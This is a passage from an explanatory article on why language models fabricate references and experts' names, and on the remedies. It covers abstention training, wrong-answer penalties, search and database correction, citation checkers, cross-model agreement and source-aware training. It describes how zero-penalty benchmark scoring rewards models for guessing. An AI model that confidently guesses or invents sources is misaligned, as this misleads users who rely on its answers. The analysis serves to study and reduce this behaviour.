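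### Does the model assemble references from parts?

The accuracy figures are more informative about this than the neurons. If the five fields succeeded or failed independently, the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model would get all of them right with a probability of

$$0.131\times0.402\times0.406\times0.386\times0.535\approx0.004$$

or 0.4 per cent. In fact, 8.0 per cent of its references were entirely correct, about 18 times as many. Some of this comes from differences between topics, since every field is easier on a topic the model knows well. But it also suggests that the model often recalls several fields of a well-known paper together.

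The same model gave correct titles in 40.2 per cent of references but correct authors in only 13.1 per cent, so at least two-thirds of the references with a correct title had an error in the authors. These references can't be complete inventions, because their titles are real. The model may have reproduced the author list imperfectly, with some names missing or altered, or it may have combined a memorised title with authors from another record or a general pattern. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the wrong authors resemble the real ones.

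Errors in one field are also linked to errors in others. In the tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, when the authors were wrong, the title was also wrong 71 per cent of the time, but when the title was wrong, the authors were wrong only 33 per cent of the time. The models could search the web, so some errors came from finding the wrong paper or copying its details incorrectly.

A separate error signal for each field would be consistent with recombination, because different records could supply different fields. It would be equally consistent with pattern completion and distorted recall, since a model can remember a paper's title and fill in its venue from a general pattern. The signal indicates only whether a field is wrong, so it could be the same whether a surname came from one bibliography or ten thousand.

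To link neurons to documents, researchers would have to trace which training text shaped the neurons. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this for attention heads in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, using influence functions to estimate how each training sample affected a particular head instead of the model's output. They studied heads in small models with up to 160 million weights, including heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier in the text. Removing high-influence samples, up to 10 per cent of the training set, delayed or weakened these heads, while removing random samples made little difference. Many of the influential samples were repetitive code and markup. Even without those samples, the heads eventually reached similar strength, which suggests that they depend on the training text as a whole.

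Outsiders can't do the same for Qwen2.5's citation neurons, because its training data isn't public. In an open model such as Olmo 3, the method might identify bibliographies that made a neuron respond to doubtful author names. Researchers would still have to trace the probability of a particular false name to find out where it came from.

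## What prevents fabricated people and sources

Most remedies for fabrication don't require anyone to know where a false name came from. If a model declines to answer, it produces no false reference, and if software looks up every reference, it can catch both distorted copies and complete inventions. Tracing matters mainly to developers who want to change the training data. (Changing a model's internal workings hasn't helped much so far, since silencing the neurons that Chen and colleagues linked to citation errors barely improved accuracy.)

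### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Abstention is the natural remedy for pattern completion. Developers can teach it in post-training by including questions that the model can't answer. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. Collect factual questions with known answers, and write others about people and papers that don't exist.
2. Ask the model each question several times.
3. If its answers to a question are mostly right, use the right answer as the training example. If they are mostly wrong, or the question has no answer, use "I don't know".
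4. Train the model further on these examples.

The answers in step 2 have to come from the model being trained, because different models have learned different facts. Training a model to give answers it hasn't learned would teach it to make up details, while training it to decline questions it could have answered would make it less useful.

The unanswerable questions used in training need to vary too. If they are all about invented names, the model may learn to decline only when a name looks unfamiliar. That wouldn't have stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku from crediting a famous paper to Andrej Karpathy, whose name it recognised. It might not help someone who asks for an expert on tide gauges either, because that request contains no name. The training would also need questions about the lesser-known work of famous people, and requests for experts on subjects that nobody studies.

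### Scoring that rewards guessing

Abstention training competes with everything else that rewards an answer. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", and takes off *λ* points for a wrong answer. A model that would be right with probability *p* gains by guessing if

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that most influential benchmarks set *λ*, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero. Every guess is then worth making, even a guess at someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Developers who compare models by these scores will favour models that guess, and if they use the same scoring as a reward in training, they will directly teach models to guess.

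Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A penalty of 3 points makes answering worthwhile only when the model is at least 75 per cent confident, and a penalty of 9 points raises that threshold to 90 per cent. This is easy to do, but it works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. What it calls the hallucination rate is

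$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{questions declined}}$$

so questions that the model answers correctly don't count. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate in November was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives 50 per cent for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's newer model therefore guesses more readily than the one before it.

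A model can get a low rate by declining nearly everything. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a rate of 1 per cent for MiniCPM5-1B, whose name suggests about a billion weights and which probably can't answer many of the questions. To judge the cost of abstaining, we also need the number of right answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives this for an earlier version of the test, and the other columns follow from it:

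| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 7.5% | 42.5% |

For every 100 questions, GPT-6 Astra gives 13 more right answers than Argon and about 11 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the two models score almost the same, and the company's own overall scores for them were 43 and 42. If a wrong answer loses more than about 1.14 points, Argon does better. Most researchers would probably say that the harm from a false reference in their paper is more than 1.14 times the benefit of another real one. These were general factual questions, though, and the rates depend on the version of the test; Argon's was 15 per cent on this one.

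A model can be cautious without getting fewer answers right. On the newer version, Carbon got 58 per cent right, ten percentage points more than Argon, and guessed on only 11 per cent of the rest. Artificial Analysis doesn't describe how Google trained either model, so we can't attribute their low guessing rates to a particular method.

Abstention is harder to recognise in citation figures. GPT-5-mini had the lowest share of unconfirmed citations in Naser's audit. Naser suggests that it may cite only when it is confident, because it gave 3,555 citations while a DeepSeek model gave 8,471, but it may instead have copied most of its citations from lists in the prompts. Judging by the numbers of topics and repetitions, each model seems to have received 606 prompts that asked it to recall papers and another 606 that told it to choose five from a supplied list. Choosing five each time would account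 for 3,030 of GPT-5-mini's citations, so it may have recalled only about 500 papers, fewer than one per recall prompt. If most of its 406 unconfirmed citations were among those 500, it recalled papers poorly, and its low overall rate came from copying the lists.

### What search fixes

Searching helps when a model fabricates something because it lacks a record, since the search can supply that record. To measure how well this works, Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for references to 931 real papers in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographies. The models could search the web, and did for 97.4 per cent of the references.

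They got 83.6 per cent of the fields right, but only 50.9 per cent of the references were right in every field. Accuracy depended heavily on the paper:

| Papers | Correct fields | Fully correct references, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 43–50% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 23–39% |

Most of the errors were omissions. Models left out 10.1 per cent of all fields and got 3.5 per cent partly right. Another 1.0 per cent came from a different paper or version, and 1.8 per cent had no identifiable source. That last figure is probably too high. A language model assigned these labels, and when a person rechecked 158 fields it had labelled as fabricated, in this and later parts of the study, they agreed with only 98 of the labels.

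Rao and Callison-Burch conclude from the gap between famous and recent papers that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. They suspect that a model often finds the right paper but then writes the details from memory, although the companies' search tools don't show which details came from a web page. But memory can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7 per cent for those published in 2025 to 34.6 per cent for those from 2026, and its training data ended before either year. Slow indexing by search engines is a more likely reason for that fall.

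The quality of the search also matters more than the number of sources consulted. GPT-5 typically consulted 50 sources for each reference and Gemini only 8, yet Gemini got 83.4 per cent of the fields right for recent papers, compared with 56.9 per cent for GPT-5.

### Copying the record instead of rewriting it

Rao and Callison-Burch then added a correction step. Software looked up each paper's official record in bibliographic databases and checked that the title roughly matched the one the model had given. The model then received both versions and had to replace its own details with those from the database. This raised the share of correct fields from 83.6 to 91.5 per cent and the share of fully correct references from 50.9 to 78.3 per cent. Only 0.8 per cent of the fields that had been correct became wrong.

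GPT-5 and Claude did less well when they had to call the lookup tool themselves while searching. Their accuracy rose from 80.9 to 85.3 per cent, and they introduced errors into 4.8 per cent of the correct fields. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the difference to separating the search from the revision. The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because in the published procedure for the separate correction step, the software gets the paper's web address or DOI from the study's own data, whereas the models calling the tool had to find it. A user who has only a title would also have to find it.

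The errors that remain are mostly the serious ones. When the models called the tool themselves, they corrected about half of the missing and partly correct fields, but only 18 per cent of the fabricated ones and 15 per cent of those taken from another paper. If a model has chosen the wrong paper, a lookup returns an accurate record of that paper. The separate correction step did better on such fields, but it fully repaired only two of the 14 references that consisted largely of another paper's details. About 11 per cent of the models' lookups found nothing, most often for recent papers.

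It may work better still to have software produce the final reference instead of the model. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a 2026 test by Szeider in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify papers from deliberately vague descriptions. When software exported the chosen record directly from the dblp database, 82.7 per cent of the references were perfect, compared with 28.2 per cent with web search alone.

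Every request in the BibTeX study named a real paper, so its error rates don't measure how often a model with search invents one. When a user asks for papers on a subject, developers could prevent most inventions by letting the model choose only from records that a database has returned. But the database has to be reliable. Google Scholar lists the non-existent paper in Tay's example, and the Zenodo records under the name Elena Vasquez have working DOIs.

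### Checking references afterwards

Publishers can check references without knowing whether a model wrote them, or which one. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPTZero's commercial checker on 467 false citations from real manuscripts and databases, and the checker flagged 338 of them, or 72 per cent. The study counted a citation as false if any key detail was wrong, so some of the 129 that the checker missed may refer to real papers but contain small errors.

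Even a good checker produces many false alarms, because most references are real. Suppose it catches 72 per cent of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real ones. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv in August 2025 were fabricated. At that rate, the checker would flag about 280 fabricated references and 1,000 real ones out of 100,000. Someone would still have to check each flagged reference, but that is far less work than checking all 100,000.

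An editor can repair a false reference that can be traced to a real source, but has to delete one that can't, along with any claim that depends on it. *CiteAnchor* (2026) describes a test in which a language model receives a citation and the database records found for it, and judges whether the citation is correct, wrong but traceable to one of the records, or wrong with no identifiable source. The test traces citations to published records instead of training data. It also shares a problem with Naser's typology, because a completely invented title on a heavily studied subject will resemble some real paper. "Repairing" such a reference would add a paper to the bibliography that nobody had meant to cite.

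### When several models agree

Agreement between models is a cheaper check, since it needs no database. Naser counted how many of the ten models gave each title, and then how many of those titles matched a real paper:

| Models that gave the title | Share confirmed as real |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 87.4% |
| 3 | 91.8% |
| 4 | 92.1% |
| 5 or more | 97% |

Of the titles that at least three models gave, 95.6 per cent were real. When a single model received the same request three times, 88.9 per cent of the titles it gave at least twice were real, compared with 28.6 per cent of those it gave only once. Either filter takes at least three queries.

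Both filters assume that models have a common source for real papers but not for invented ones. If three models each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of inventing a particular title, and they do so independently, the chance that all three invent it is one in a trillion.

The measured rates may overstate how well the filters work, though. Some prompts supplied a list of papers, and Naser doesn't report the rates for those prompts separately. Models choosing from the same list will naturally agree, and the papers on it are presumably real. The filters also discard real papers that only one model names. Naser doesn't say how many, but they are likely to be less famous papers, which a researcher may need most. Agreement between closely related models is also weaker evidence that a paper is real. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54 per cent of their combined titles, compared with 15 to 25 per cent for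 most pairs.

A filter that keeps names on which repeated answers agree can keep an invented person and drop a real one if the invented name is a learned default. Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 66 per cent of its replies when asked for a fictional expert. If it did the same when asked for a real one, her name would appear in at least two of three attempts 73 per cent of the time. A real specialist whom the model names in 10 per cent of its replies would appear that often less than 3 per cent of the time.

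Asking other companies' models helps only if they have different defaults. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly do, but the name Elias is common in stories by Gemini, GPT and Olmo, and models can pick up habits from one another's text. If three models each gave the same invented name in 20 per cent of their replies, all three would give it about once in 125 attempts, far more often than they would all invent the same title. Models can also agree on a false reference if it has spread across the web and several of them have learned it.

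### Training a model to name its source

Another approach is to record where information comes from during training. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes an early version with two stages. First, developers give every pretraining document a unique identifier, so that the model can learn to connect the two. They then train the model on example questions, each with an answer and the identifier of a document that supports it. To test whether the skill generalizes, they ask about pretraining documents that were not in those examples.

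Models are bad at recalling arbitrary identifiers such as document numbers. Nothing in a document about tide gauges suggests that its number is 48213, and if the document appears only once in the training data, the number appears with it only once. A model that can't recall the number can still produce a plausible one, as it can with a DOI.

*Cite Pretrain* (2025) uses document titles as identifiers instead. Its simplest version continues pretraining an existing model on documents, each followed by its title. A title is easier to recall because it reflects the document's contents, but it is also easier to invent for the same reason. The method therefore lets the model cite only titles of documents in the collection. Software can enforce this by allowing, at every step, only tokens that continue a known title.

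This makes it impossible to cite a document that doesn't exist, but the model can still attach a real title to a claim the document doesn't support. *Cite Pretrain* therefore also measures precision (how many of the cited documents support the claim) and recall (how many of the supporting documents the model cites). A cited document may also be wrong or unhelpful. For example, if the model learned a false reference from a bibliography, it could correctly name that bibliography as its source.

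For an invented person, the method should find no source, and software could then withhold the name. Abstention would then depend on documents instead of confidence. However, the method doesn't identify what caused an answer, because a document can support a statement that the model would have made without it.

The main drawback is that developers have to prepare the documents and train on them in this way before anyone asks a question. More generally, according to Pang and colleagues, marking sources in advance gives explicit attributions but requires changes to the data or the training, while tracing an output afterwards works on existing models but gives only probable answers.

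### Changing the data for rare facts

If a model fabricates because a fact appears too rarely in its training data, developers could repeat that fact. They would need to count how often the fact appears, but not trace any particular error. The evidence that repetition helps is mixed. Repeating some biographies reduced false output in one of Miao and Kearns' models without making it much more accurate about particular people. Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiments on overshadowing suggest that the first few extra copies of a rare fact would help most.

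Repeating references in training data uses many tokens to do what a database does better. Suppose a developer wanted a model to memorize 100 million papers, and each paper had a 100-token record that had to appear 50 times in training. The records would take up 500 billion tokens, more than 8 per cent of the 5.9 trillion used to pretrain Olmo 3. A database would store each record once, in about 40 gigabytes of text altogether, and the developer could add new papers every day.

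Removing data can correct an error when one fact crowds out another, as seemed to happen in tests by Sindlinger and colleagues. But the model may then get the deleted fact wrong, so adding examples of the rarer fact is usually better.

### Why deleting one name can produce another

After a developer deletes the source of a fabrication, users can still make the request that led to it. If the developer deletes every page from which a model learned the surname Oakhurst, the model will probably offer another surname when a user asks for an expert on tide gauges, because the probability it gave to Oakhurst shifts to the alternatives.

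When a learned default is removed, much of its share can pass to a single alternative. In the earlier example of 96 names, removing the leading name and retraining the model at power 5 would raise the runner-up from 2.8 to 25 per cent. Something like this may have happened when Elena Vasquez replaced Elena Rodriguez in Claude, although nobody outside Anthropic knows what changed in the training data.

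Rebalancing removes the lead that some names have at the start. If all 96 names are equally common at first, they stay equally common whatever the power, and no default appears. A developer could approximate this by replacing recurring names in the post-training data with names drawn at random from a long list. This would clearly improve fiction. It could make answers to factual questions worse, because the model would invent just as many experts, and readers would lose the warning sign of a familiar name. Someone who has read about Elena Vasquez may be suspicious when she appears again, but would have no such reason to suspect Miriam Oakhurst.

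Simple text search is enough to find a recurring name, or a false reference that has spread across the web. Stronger tracing methods are more useful for finding the examples that teach a model to invent things at all. Ladhak and colleagues did this for news summaries, and judged the result by counting every mention of a person who wasn't in the article. That is the right test for any change to the data, because a developer who counts only the deleted name will see it disappear and may not notice that another invented name has replaced it.
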